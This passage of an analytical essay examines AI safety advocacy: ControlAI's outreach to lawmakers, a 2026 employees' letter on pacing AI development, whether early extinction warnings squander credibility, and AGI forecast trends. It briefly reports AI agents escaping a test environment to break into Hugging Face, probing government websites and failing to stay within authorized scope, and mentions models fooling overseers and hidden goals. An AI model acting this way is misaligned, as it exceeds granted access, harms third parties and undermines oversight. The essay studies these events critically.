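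He admitted that each of them had taken the same events as support for what they already believed. California passed a milder AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025, which fits the friend's theory somewhat better. But passing modest disclosure rules doesn't show whether a blunter campaign could have won the stronger rules Soares wanted. The friend later said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, but added that courage working in 2025 didn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

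### ControlAI's count of lawmakers

ControlAI has tried explicit warnings on a larger scale. Its director, Andrea Miotti (2026), wrote in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026. More than 110 lawmakers in the United Kingdom supported its campaign, including about half of those it had briefed. He credited the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. These figures are the organization's own.

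*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author (May 2026), compares ControlAI's work with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI started without any parliamentary contacts and gained 125 supporters in sixteen months with about three people working on British lawmakers. The two writers ranked it at or near the top for speed. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclosed that ControlAI staff had founded the group and commented on a draft.

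However, the 125 supporters include members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. Counting only MPs makes the ranking look less impressive.

| Campaign | Request | MPs who signed | Duration | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
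| Zero Hour | Climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on the European Union | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

The other causes were familiar before their campaigns began. When the People's Pledge started, 61 percent of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI was asking about something many lawmakers had never heard of, so 35 MPs a year is still a good result for three people. But comparing it with climate campaigns can't show that blunt warnings about AI work better than cautious ones. Testing that would require giving similar lawmakers a briefing that left out extinction. Alfour says ControlAI's earlier campaigns, which covered deepfakes and other topics as well as extinction, had unclear results, but gives no figures. Lawmakers who agree to a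 meeting are also probably more interested than those who ignore the email.

The supporters endorsed a milder position than ControlAI's own, which is that superintelligence should be prohibited worldwide. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. It mentions extinction only to report that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads had called reducing the risk a global priority. A lawmaker could sign the statement because she worries about cyberattacks, without having a view on whether AI will kill everyone.

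One reader of Alfour's essay looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found one speech about superintelligence, by Ben Lake. For the others, the reader found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes, data centers and sexualized images. Thirty-three MPs had recently signed a different motion about AI, so a few dozen signatures might not mean much. Alfour answered that many experts had told him it was impossible to talk to politicians about extinction, and that they had been wrong. His evidence for that narrower point is good. But the essay also dismissed people who test models for dangerous behavior as avoiding the real task, even though such testing had given the blunt campaign evidence to cite, with Lake's speech relying on Apollo Research's experiments.

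Besides gathering signatures, ControlAI helped draft an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. A cross-party group of MPs proposed it in March 2026, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

The public may be harder to win over than Alfour's experience with lawmakers suggests. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, an organizer at the advocacy group Humans First, thought people had more immediate worries, such as jobs, and that "it doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Alfour could reply that few people have heard the argument properly, but those who have may still put their jobs first, and he would then have to do the persuasion he skipped.

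### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 1,134, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

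The signers wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers and said "they don't want a pause".

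The letter was cautious by the standards of this debate. It doesn't mention extinction, although the heads of three of these companies had signed a statement in 2023 that did. The Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence was far more direct, and it had over 50,000 signatories according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Soares called the employees' letter progress but "a far cry from real candor". He thought it should have said that society might need the option to stop before automated research went out of control.

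Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, agreed with Soares about that sentence. But he thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures, and that its authors had chosen well. Nobody tried the blunter version, so neither his view nor Soares's has been tested. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language.

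### Warnings, recruitment or experience

Each side of the older dispute could claim the letter as a success. Explicit campaigners had spent years describing AI that improves itself until nobody can control it, which was what the signers feared. Some signers used similar language in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", and his colleague Micah Carroll said the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. But another OpenAI employee who signed opposed stopping and called this the first letter of its kind that seemed meaningfully reasonable, so the earlier letters had evidently not persuaded that signer. Warnings alone also don't explain why the letter appeared in 2026, more than three years after the big public statements.

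Defenders of gradual outreach could point to who signed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, and three of them, Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, signed. So did Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith, whose talk on existential risk had come last in Gates and Burns's pilot. Many other signers work on safety, in teams that grew partly through years of recruitment. However, Amodei and Olah were trying to interest other people in 2016, and their signatures don't show that technical framing changed anyone's mind. It would be better evidence if many signers had entered the field through a robustness problem and later come to fear a loss of control, but nobody has published a count of such signers.

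Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of staff signed the letter at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The figures are rough, since the letter's Google signers may not all have worked at DeepMind. People at all three companies had seen very capable models, so seeing them can't easily explain a fivefold difference. Anthropic probably attracted more people who were already worried, and its chief executive's signature may also have encouraged his staff to sign.

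Experience better explains the timing. The letter came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One OpenAI signer, Geoff Penington, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find. But the letter's central idea was older than the disclosure. In June Anthropic had published research on how much of its code its models were writing, and had argued that the world lacked tools to pace the acceleration deliberately. The break-in may have added many signatures to a request that people were already preparing to make.

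Readers of Leahy and Alfour's essay debated a version of this question in 2023. One thought that laboratory heads had helped public campaigners enormously by acknowledging the risk. Another replied that those leaders and other famous scientists had already known the arguments but took them seriously only after seeing AI do impressive things. If that is right, earlier warnings may have given the employees of 2026 a way to interpret what they saw. An engineer who had never heard of loss of control might have treated the Hugging Face break-in as an ordinary security failure.

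It is just as hard to say what moves politicians. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the models' recent behavior a "warning shot" and urged companies to coordinate their pace. But they had been worried enough to write those laws before the incidents.

The signers' own accounts are some help, but people don't always know what changed their minds. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He works at Google and was answering people who suspected the signers of advertising their products or seeking favorable regulation. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signers felt a general unease that had several causes. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers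 left a public comment.

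## The argument that urgent warnings spend credibility

Alfour thought the safety community had warned the public ten years late. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had worked on existential risk for years, shared the fear behind the warnings but worried that they had succeeded too early. In a forum post in June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, he asked what would happen if the advocates were right about the danger but seemed to have been wrong about the timing.

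### The 2028 scenario

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AI that posed an existential risk was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. He admitted he had no rigorous model for this and didn't rule out a decade or less. But the public was hearing a more urgent message. His colleagues outside the field often seemed to think timelines were short, and Geoffrey Hinton was publicly saying 5 to 20 years, sometimes without caveats.

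He then imagined the next few years on his own timelines, with no extinction-level disaster. People enjoy the benefits of ordinary AI and suffer the harms that AI ethics researchers had warned about, perhaps in a somewhat worse form. By 2028, he wrote, "that whole 2023 furore is starting to look a bit silly", and people remember it as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that many regard as a failed prophecy of collapse. Politicians who took the warnings seriously are embarrassed. AI is only then becoming dangerous, so advocates need leaders' support just when leaders are least willing to give it. The advocates have cried wolf, losing the trust they need for a later warning because an earlier one seemed not to come true.

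How much this would matter depends on when dangerous AI arrives. The warnings of 2023 would have been timely if it came in 2027. By 2053, people would have had 25 years to forget the embarrassment, and different officials would be in charge. The loss of credibility would probably do the most harm if dangerous AI arrived in the early or middle 2030s, while people still remembered the false alarm.

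Even then, an early warning might do more good than harm. Suppose an advocate in 2023 gives dangerous AI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2028. Suppose also that a loud warning lowers the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points if it arrives by then, and otherwise raises the later risk by one point through lost trust. The two effects cancel, since 0.2 × 4 and 0.8 × 1 both equal 0.8. At a 10 percent chance of early arrival, the warning does harm on balance, and at 40 percent it does good. Shorter timelines therefore weaken Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection, but the advocate also has to guess how much a missed date would reduce trust, which nobody has measured for AI.

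Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the awareness raised by the warnings might well prove necessary so early, even with decades left, because recruiting experts, writing sound regulation and perhaps agreeing not to build certain systems could take that long. He advised advocates to say openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it was quite likely more than a decade away. They could still explain that people should discuss it now because it might come sooner, some choices would have lasting consequences, and the problem needed far more work than it was getting.

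He also warned advocates not to celebrate, since most AI researchers probably still saw no serious, imminent danger. He wanted them to stop antagonizing researchers who studied present harms, because those researchers were likely to look right in five years. The two groups already agreed on much, including outside evaluation of AI systems, licensing, liability and oversight of powerful technology companies.

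### Visible progress and visible benefits

One reader replied that even if transformative AI was twenty or thirty years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, and people would sense that more was coming. The reader thought people would be unlikely to accuse anyone of crying wolf about a technology that had become more important in the meantime. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument and thought it was plausible or even likely. Another reader expected the same even if research stagnated, because personal assistants and AI companions would still change education and work.

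One reader replied that impressive AI might discredit the warnings faster. People who used it every day, benefited from it and saw no large-scale harm would conclude that the "doomers" had tried to slow down something wonderful. The reader doubted that politicians, pundits and celebrities would stay interested, since they had "the collective attention span of a fish". If AI did cause visible harm, such as job losses or misinformation, the reader expected people to demand limits on how industry used it, while research into more capable and riskier systems continued.

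The first two readers gave good reasons to think AI would seem important, but that doesn't mean it would seem dangerous. Most people think electricity changed the world, and few are afraid of it. The warnings would probably keep their credibility through a long wait only if people saw AI misbehave in ways that resembled what the advocates had described.

### If alignment appears to go well

A warning can seem wrong about the difficulty of alignment as well as about dates. MIRI was saying that nobody was likely to solve alignment in time. In the discussion of its January 2024 strategy update, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had argued with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, considered what would happen if there seemed to be progress over the next few years. He thought MIRI and its allies might lose so much credibility that they could no longer switch to another message about AI risk.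 The progress might be real, since he was less sure than Yudkowsky that alignment was so hard, or it might be fake progress that most people couldn't tell from real progress.

Dai had other messages in mind because he thought solving alignment would remove only part of the danger. He put the chance of doom from alignment failure at about 50 percent, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeded at about 50 percent, which together imply about a 75 percent chance of doom. By doom he meant losing most of the future's potential value, including by extinction. He feared, for instance, that people could not yet be trusted with godlike power, and that AI could easily persuade them of strange beliefs. A public that had heard only about alignment might think that solving it had ended the danger. Dai also worried that one organization's mistake could discredit everyone who called for a pause.

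One person replied that MIRI should say what it believed and accept the consequences. If alignment turned out to be much easier than MIRI claimed, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects and trust the organizations that had judged the difficulty correctly. Someone who appeared to work at MIRI agreed, and added that MIRI's case did not rest entirely on the claim that a solution was generations away, which policymakers would find hard to check. They could more easily see that the problem was unsolved, that experts disagreed about how to solve it, and that most leaders in the field seemed to see a serious chance of not solving it in time.

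The same person was reluctant to emphasize the danger of people misusing very powerful AI. Governments that heard this message might each try to build such systems before somebody worse did. MIRI expected the first superintelligent systems to escape everyone's control, so it thought such a race would be disastrous.

Accepting the consequences is a good answer if MIRI turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't address fake progress, which would shift public trust toward the people who had misjudged the problem. Something like this dispute had begun by May 2024. A critic of MIRI's communications strategy wrote that MIRI's old thought experiments, about machines that carry out wishes in disastrously literal ways, had aged badly now that language models basically did what people wanted. An official has no simple way of finding out whether the models' behavior is evidence that alignment is easier than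 MIRI thought or has little bearing on systems much more capable than people.

### The reaction to GPT-5

People were accusing advocates of crying wolf soon after the warnings. At a *New York Times* event in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that some listeners were starting to discount the predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". The main public warnings of 2023 had not said that existing systems would end the world, and they gave no date for a catastrophe. But some advocates had made the accusation easier. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed demanding rules for models that had used as few as 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations in training, although Meta had already released a model above that level. Listeners can easily remember a proposal for caution like this as a prediction of disaster.

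The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived the complaint. Sam Altman had said the model felt like "a PhD-level expert" in every topic. Users ran into a string of bugs, and OpenAI abruptly withdrew its older models and then restored them. According to the introduction to a December 2025 *MIT Technology Review* article, which Obsolete reprinted, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong".

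Daniel Kokotajlo described the two men's statements as "deranged and/or dishonest" and said that AI policy seemed to be getting worse. Jeffrey Ladish, another safety researcher, was relieved that AGI looked further off, saying "Thank God we have more time". The people interviewed had gained a little time but feared losing the political will to use it. They worried about what that would mean for the implementation of the European Union's AI Act, California's new safety law and some Congress members' new interest in AGI.

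This resembled Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario but happened about three years earlier. However, much of the hype that GPT-5 failed to justify had come from its developer, OpenAI. The model also achieved record scores on some tests, so the disappointment was partly about how it felt to use. And the article placed Sacks and Krishnan among people who already feared overregulation. The episode is good evidence that opponents will use a disappointing release against safety advocates, but only weak evidence that people who had trusted those advocates changed their minds.

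Some people may also have become more receptive to warnings, and a warning that loses credibility with one government can still gain it with another. Hinton said the biggest change in recent years was that people who were hard to dismiss, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, were now calling AI dangerous. He and Schmidt had recently spoken to Shanghai's party secretary, a member of China's Politburo, and Hinton thought the secretary understood the danger.

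Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thought urgent warnings had done harm whether or not anyone stopped believing them. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argued that their biggest effect was to make generative AI companies more powerful than they deserved, on the strength of promises they hadn't kept. Marcus also complained that the warnings had drowned out calmer predictions. He wanted much more work on AI safety and said that even ten to twenty years was not a lot of time. But he objected to telling people that AGI was almost here, a message that may attract investors as well as regulators.

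Public opinion then changed again within months. In 2026 UnHerd reported that confidence in AI had "roared back", along with predictions of doom. Confidence had collapsed the year before, partly because one study found that 95 percent of business pilot projects brought no positive return. The article suggested the revival might be a last effort to stop a financial bubble from bursting. This is close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, since people who take renewed alarm for salesmanship may ignore it even when there is new evidence.

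Other people predicted badly too, not just advocates. A writer at The Argument who reviewed people's forecasts for 2025 was struck by how poorly those made "from vibes" had done, and criticized both people who hated AI and so assumed it would fail and people who assumed it would smoothly make everyone richer. If many forecasters are wrong, a missed date may do less damage to any one forecaster's credibility.

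### The events of 2026

By October 2026, the alarm of 2023 looked much less silly than Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared. In July, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had since paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Later that month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

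In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, this time after its agents probed US government websites. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a planned release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. So alignment did not appear to be going especially well, and Dai's worry about apparent success looked less pressing than it had in 2024.

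These events weaken the forecast that nothing would happen by 2028 to make the warnings look reasonable. They fit the reply that AI would keep producing visible change, and some of that change was alarming. They don't yet settle the matter, even for 2028. None of the incidents was close to a catastrophe, and if companies fix the problems, people may remember 2026 as a year of ordinary security failures. The pauses were responses to incidents and internal tests, so they don't show that the warnings of 2023 had persuaded anyone.

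They also don't show that missed dates are harmless. A forecaster who predicts a storm for Monday may keep her audience if one arrives on Tuesday, but that doesn't show how the audience would have reacted if no storm had come for a month. To measure the effect of a missed date, researchers would have to follow people who heard a dated warning and then saw the date pass quietly. In 2026 the employees' letter and the break-in kept the subject in the news, which gave some help to anybody who had warned too early.

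### Tornadoes, sirens and volcanoes

The best evidence on false alarms comes from other dangers. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false, and forecasters have long worried that this makes people complacent. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 804 people in counties that had received warnings between 2008 and 2010, asking them within a month of each event what they had done. The proportion of a county's warnings that were false predicted whether residents took protective action, but not how many false alarms they thought there were.

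Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached a more reassuring result by matching four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States to five years of local warning records. On average, about 88 percent of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false, and for about 30 percent of respondents, all of them had been false. Yet respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and the actual proportion of false alarms did not predict whether they took protective action.

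Oddly, people who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, as were people who rated the alerts as more accurate. Perhaps residents who follow the weather closely notice both the accurate alerts and the false alarms, and take shelter because they are paying attention. Lim and colleagues concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown.

Casualty records are more worrying. The economists Simmons and Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that raising an area's false alarm ratio by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between areas, increased expected deaths by between 12 and 29 percent. Deaths are an indirect measure because they don't show who ignored a warning, but they are real outcomes rather than survey answers. Other researchers found that false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service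 and made people less willing to respond to hypothetical warnings.

Interviews suggest how trust might be lost. Nautilus describes Carnation, a town where a warning siren had given many false alarms. Becker, a resident, said that if it sounded again she would probably panic, but would then wait and try to find out whether the danger was real. She still believed in the danger but no longer trusted the siren. A legislator who had heard several warnings about AI might similarly ask for another study.

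Tornado research supports two modest conclusions about AI warnings. Frequent false alarms don't always destroy trust, and people's opinions of a warning system don't reliably predict how they will behave. But people in the Southeast know that tornadoes are real, and sheltering takes a few minutes or hours. Nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, and a government that halts its development gives up something valuable for years. Legislators may therefore tolerate fewer false alarms about AI than homeowners tolerate about tornadoes.

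A failed AI warning is also harder to identify than a failed tornado warning. Even with tornadoes, Trainor and colleagues found that people defined a false alarm in many ways. No official tells the public afterward that a warning was false. But a tornado warning covers a stated area and time. Someone who heard in 2023 that AI might kill everyone may decide after two years that the warning was false, even though the person who gave it had twenty years in mind.

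In 1976, authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a volcano in the Caribbean, but the major eruption they feared never came. The false alarm did little lasting damage. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people later judged the evacuation justified, whereas failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. Authorities may therefore lose more trust by missing a disaster than by warning of one that doesn't come. The comparison doesn't hold for extinction, because nobody would be left to blame advocates who warned too late. They could still lose credibility by warning too early.

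### Whether extinction headlines crowd out present harms

Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted better relations with researchers who work on present harms, many of whom thought extinction was a distraction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If this is right, explicit warnings make other people lose their audience, even while the advocates keep theirs.

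Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the subject would differ between groups. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and, in the later studies, how much each would matter.

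Extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who read them rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm, though this effect largely faded in the third. Every group in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

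The exception was in the second study, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running multiple tests, this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third study, these readers' ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. A single reading therefore doesn't seem to distract people much, but the experiments did not follow participants over months of news coverage.

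Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also tested the public, while critics often worry about institutions. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so extinction could displace bias or job losses from their agendas even if every citizen still cared about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes this distinction, accepting that Hoes and Gilardi weakened the simple claim about individual attention but leaving open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. The experiments also didn't measure whether participants trusted the people who gave the warnings, so they provide little evidence about whether false alarms damage credibility.

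### Ranges instead of dates

Ó hÉigeartaigh's main remedy was to be honest about uncertainty, which could reduce the credibility an advocate loses if the predicted danger doesn't arrive. Suppose a listener thinks an advocate and a skeptic are equally likely to be right, and the skeptic gives dangerous AI a 2 percent chance of arriving by 2028. If the advocate says 90 percent and 2028 passes without it, the listener should think the advocate has only about a 9 percent chance of having been the better judge. If the advocate had said 20 percent, that figure would fall only from 50 percent to about 45.

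Real listeners don't calculate like this, and a headline may turn "20 percent by 2028" into "AI could kill us by 2028". But *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports evidence that being open about uncertainty can preserve a forecaster's credibility. It says people stop complying mainly when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that repeatedly fail. It recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. People don't usually think a fire-danger rating was wrong just because the forest didn't burn that day.

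Some advocates think hedging has drawbacks too. In one forum discussion about crying wolf, a participant argued that careful language wouldn't produce urgent political action, and that overconfidence mostly lost the respect of technical experts, whose opinion now mattered less than politicians'. The same participant put the chance of doom from AGI at about 90 percent and was willing to take the blame if the world survived. For someone who believes that, giving a milder number would be dishonest. But a person can be nearly sure that AGI would be fatal and still admit to being unsure when it will arrive.

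### Commitments made in advance

Advocates can also say in advance what would make them change their message. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a forum post from mid-2025, proposed a "collective stop loss order", named after an investor's instruction to sell if a price falls too far. The author wanted the safety community to pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as in 2025. Without such a commitment, the author expected people to admit that timelines were a little longer than they had thought and then insist that AGI was just around the corner.

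The author also worried about how fear affects the people who spread it. Alarm makes sense in a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, frightened people will wear themselves out before they can fix anything. This reason for restraint would apply even if the public never lost trust. The author then speculated that early psychological trauma made some people see doom everywhere, but offered no evidence and admitted the claim would be hard to disprove.

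A reader objected to the date because most people the reader knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and did not expect anything particularly terrible by 2028. If nothing terrible had happened by then, that would be some evidence against the shortest timelines but very little against the rest. The reader suggested watching for the point at which companies could no longer scale up AI simply by spending more, because progress might then slow markedly. The author had also foreseen that if the scenario in *AI 2027* failed to come true, people could point to the great deal of attention it had attracted and claim, as an excuse, that the warning had worked.

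A commitment tied to a measurable event leaves less room for this. When 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on AGI, a commenter asked it to promise to return to its broader work if investment in AI fell below a certain amount or if models failed to reach a certain benchmark by 2030. The commenter left both figures blank. Choosing them would have forced the organization to say how much its strategy depended on AGI arriving soon. Readers might have found that useful, since the organization has since moved its forecast to a later date but kept the strategy.

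Commitments are harder for an organization that predicts the outcome but not the steps toward it. A critic of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy complained that MIRI was very confident of doom but made few predictions that anyone could check beforehand. A defender replied that people can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves. That is fair for chess, where people have watched the program win thousands of games. When Kokotajlo asked whether the same complaint applied to him, the critic said no, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Some of those predictions may fail, but because he had made them, someone who disagreed with him was already willing to listen.

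To answer Dai's worry, advocates would also have to say what kind of progress on alignment would reassure them. Good behavior by today's chatbots is probably too weak a test, since MIRI's fear concerns systems that understand their overseers well enough to fool them. In a stronger test, outside researchers might hide a dangerous goal in a model and see whether another team could find it without being told where to look. If teams kept succeeding as models became more capable, an advocate who had named the test in advance could become more optimistic without appearing to have been caught in a mistake. If they kept failing, she could cite the failures when someone claimed that alignment was going well.

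## Whether forecasts moved enough to support the change

Forecasts can explain why organizations changed course in 2023 only if the forecasts shifted around that time. Much of the best evidence about AI progress came after the warnings began, so it can help show whether the organizations turned out to be right, but not whether their decision was sensible given what they knew.

### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

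For years before ChatGPT, surveys of machine learning researchers gave similar dates for human-level machine intelligence. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave it an even chance of arriving by 2060. Among those who had also answered an earlier survey, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that this could easily have been chance.

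In 2022 and again in October 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The 2022 forecast was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a forecast of 2047 from the 2023 survey. The questions were nearly identical in both years, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording doesn't account for the thirteen-year change.

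This result came out in January 2024, too late to inform those who signed the pause letter in March 2023 or the extinction statement that May. When they signed, the forecast from the latest large survey was still 2060. The organizations had to rely on their own impressions of GPT-4, and the later survey suggests that many researchers were forming similar ones.

The early end of the researchers' forecast moved much less than the middle. In the 2022 survey, they gave a 10 percent chance of such machines by 2029. In the 2023 survey, they gave the same chance by 2027. So an advocate who worried mainly about a small chance of very early arrival had nearly as good a reason to act before ChatGPT as after it.

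The date also depended heavily on the question. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the even-chance date was 2116 instead of 2047. It's hard to see why machines that could do every task would need almost seventy more years to do every job. The change between surveys is better evidence than either date, because the wording stayed the same. Even 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, long enough for the nineteen-year program that Leong described, so a person who shared the typical researcher's forecast then had little reason to give up on slow recruitment.

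Shorter forecasts may also have made researchers easier to persuade. Gates found that researchers who thought AGI was further away were less interested in alignment, so a field that expected it thirteen years sooner was probably more willing to listen to either a blunt warning or a technical paper. That makes it harder to attribute any change in researchers' attitudes after 2023 to the warnings. It also weakens the complaint that recruitment is too slow, since a professor who has begun to worry should be quicker to persuade. Grace and colleagues tried to limit bias in who answered, but they did not survey all the same people in 2022 and 2023, so the figures can't show how many individuals changed their minds.

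### MIRI's poll of its own staff

MIRI's nine-year median comes from a poll it took in the autumn of 2023, about half a year after Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. MIRI also reported a mean of 14.6 years. One researcher expected to wait 52 years, while the majority expected less than ten. In a small poll, one long answer can raise the mean a good deal. If ten people replied, the other nine averaged about 10.4 years.

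MIRI published no earlier poll alongside this one, so the exact size of the shift in its view is unknown. If the median had fallen from twelve years before GPT-4 to nine, the chance of having at least seven more years would have dropped from 67 percent to 58 on the simple curve used earlier, which is hardly enough to overturn a strategy. A fall from thirty years to nine would have been enough, but an organization with a thirty-year median would probably not have said that it already had short timelines.

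A median forecast of nine years was a fair reason to doubt a nineteen-year program, but if MIRI's median was nearly as short in 2021, MIRI had nearly as good a reason to doubt the program then.

### What METR measured

Since March 2025, people who expect AGI soon have often pointed to a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human professional. If a model succeeds at half the tasks that take a person two hours, its "time horizon" is two hours. Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months since, a rate equal to eightfold growth in a year.

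Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was impressed but listed several cautions:

- The tasks are fairly well specified problems in software, security and machine learning, where a computer can often check the answer. AI companies train their models hardest on exactly this kind of work.
- Coding is only part of AI research. As AI takes it over, researchers spend more of their time on whatever is left.
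- The people in the comparison come to each piece of software fresh. Someone who works on it every day might finish in a tenth of the time.
- Success half the time is a long way from replacing anyone. METR's rule of thumb is that, at this level, a model always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Extra attempts don't help with tasks the model can never do.

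By mid-2026 METR also had too few long, hard tasks to measure the best models properly. Those models could often do work that would take a person 12 to 24 hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that METR's chart was misleading about ordinary work. He compared it with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that AI handled much shorter tasks there than the benchmark implied. He also found that, at 80 percent reliability, the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle had grown much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. He thought benchmarks favored neat problems because a program has to be able to grade the answers. His objection is serious for anyone who reads an AGI date straight off the chart, but it doesn't show that progress on real work had stopped.

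The chart doesn't measure danger either. AI systems can do harm whether or not people agree that they are AGI, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a much more capable system might do little harm if its developers secured it well. An advocate who uses the chart to choose between warnings and recruitment also needs a view on which abilities are dangerous.

### Shorter forecasts, then longer ones, then shorter again

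OpenAI's first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, persuaded many people in late 2024 and early 2025 that AGI was close. These people hoped that skills learned in math and coding would carry over to messier work. By late 2025 the skills didn't seem to be carrying over, and analysts thought much of the improvement came from giving models longer to think, which costs money with every question.

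*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) described the resulting change of mood. On the prediction site Metaculus, the forecast date for a demanding version of AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. The *AI 2027* team pushed its scenario's dates back by one to two years, after accounting for how improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones.

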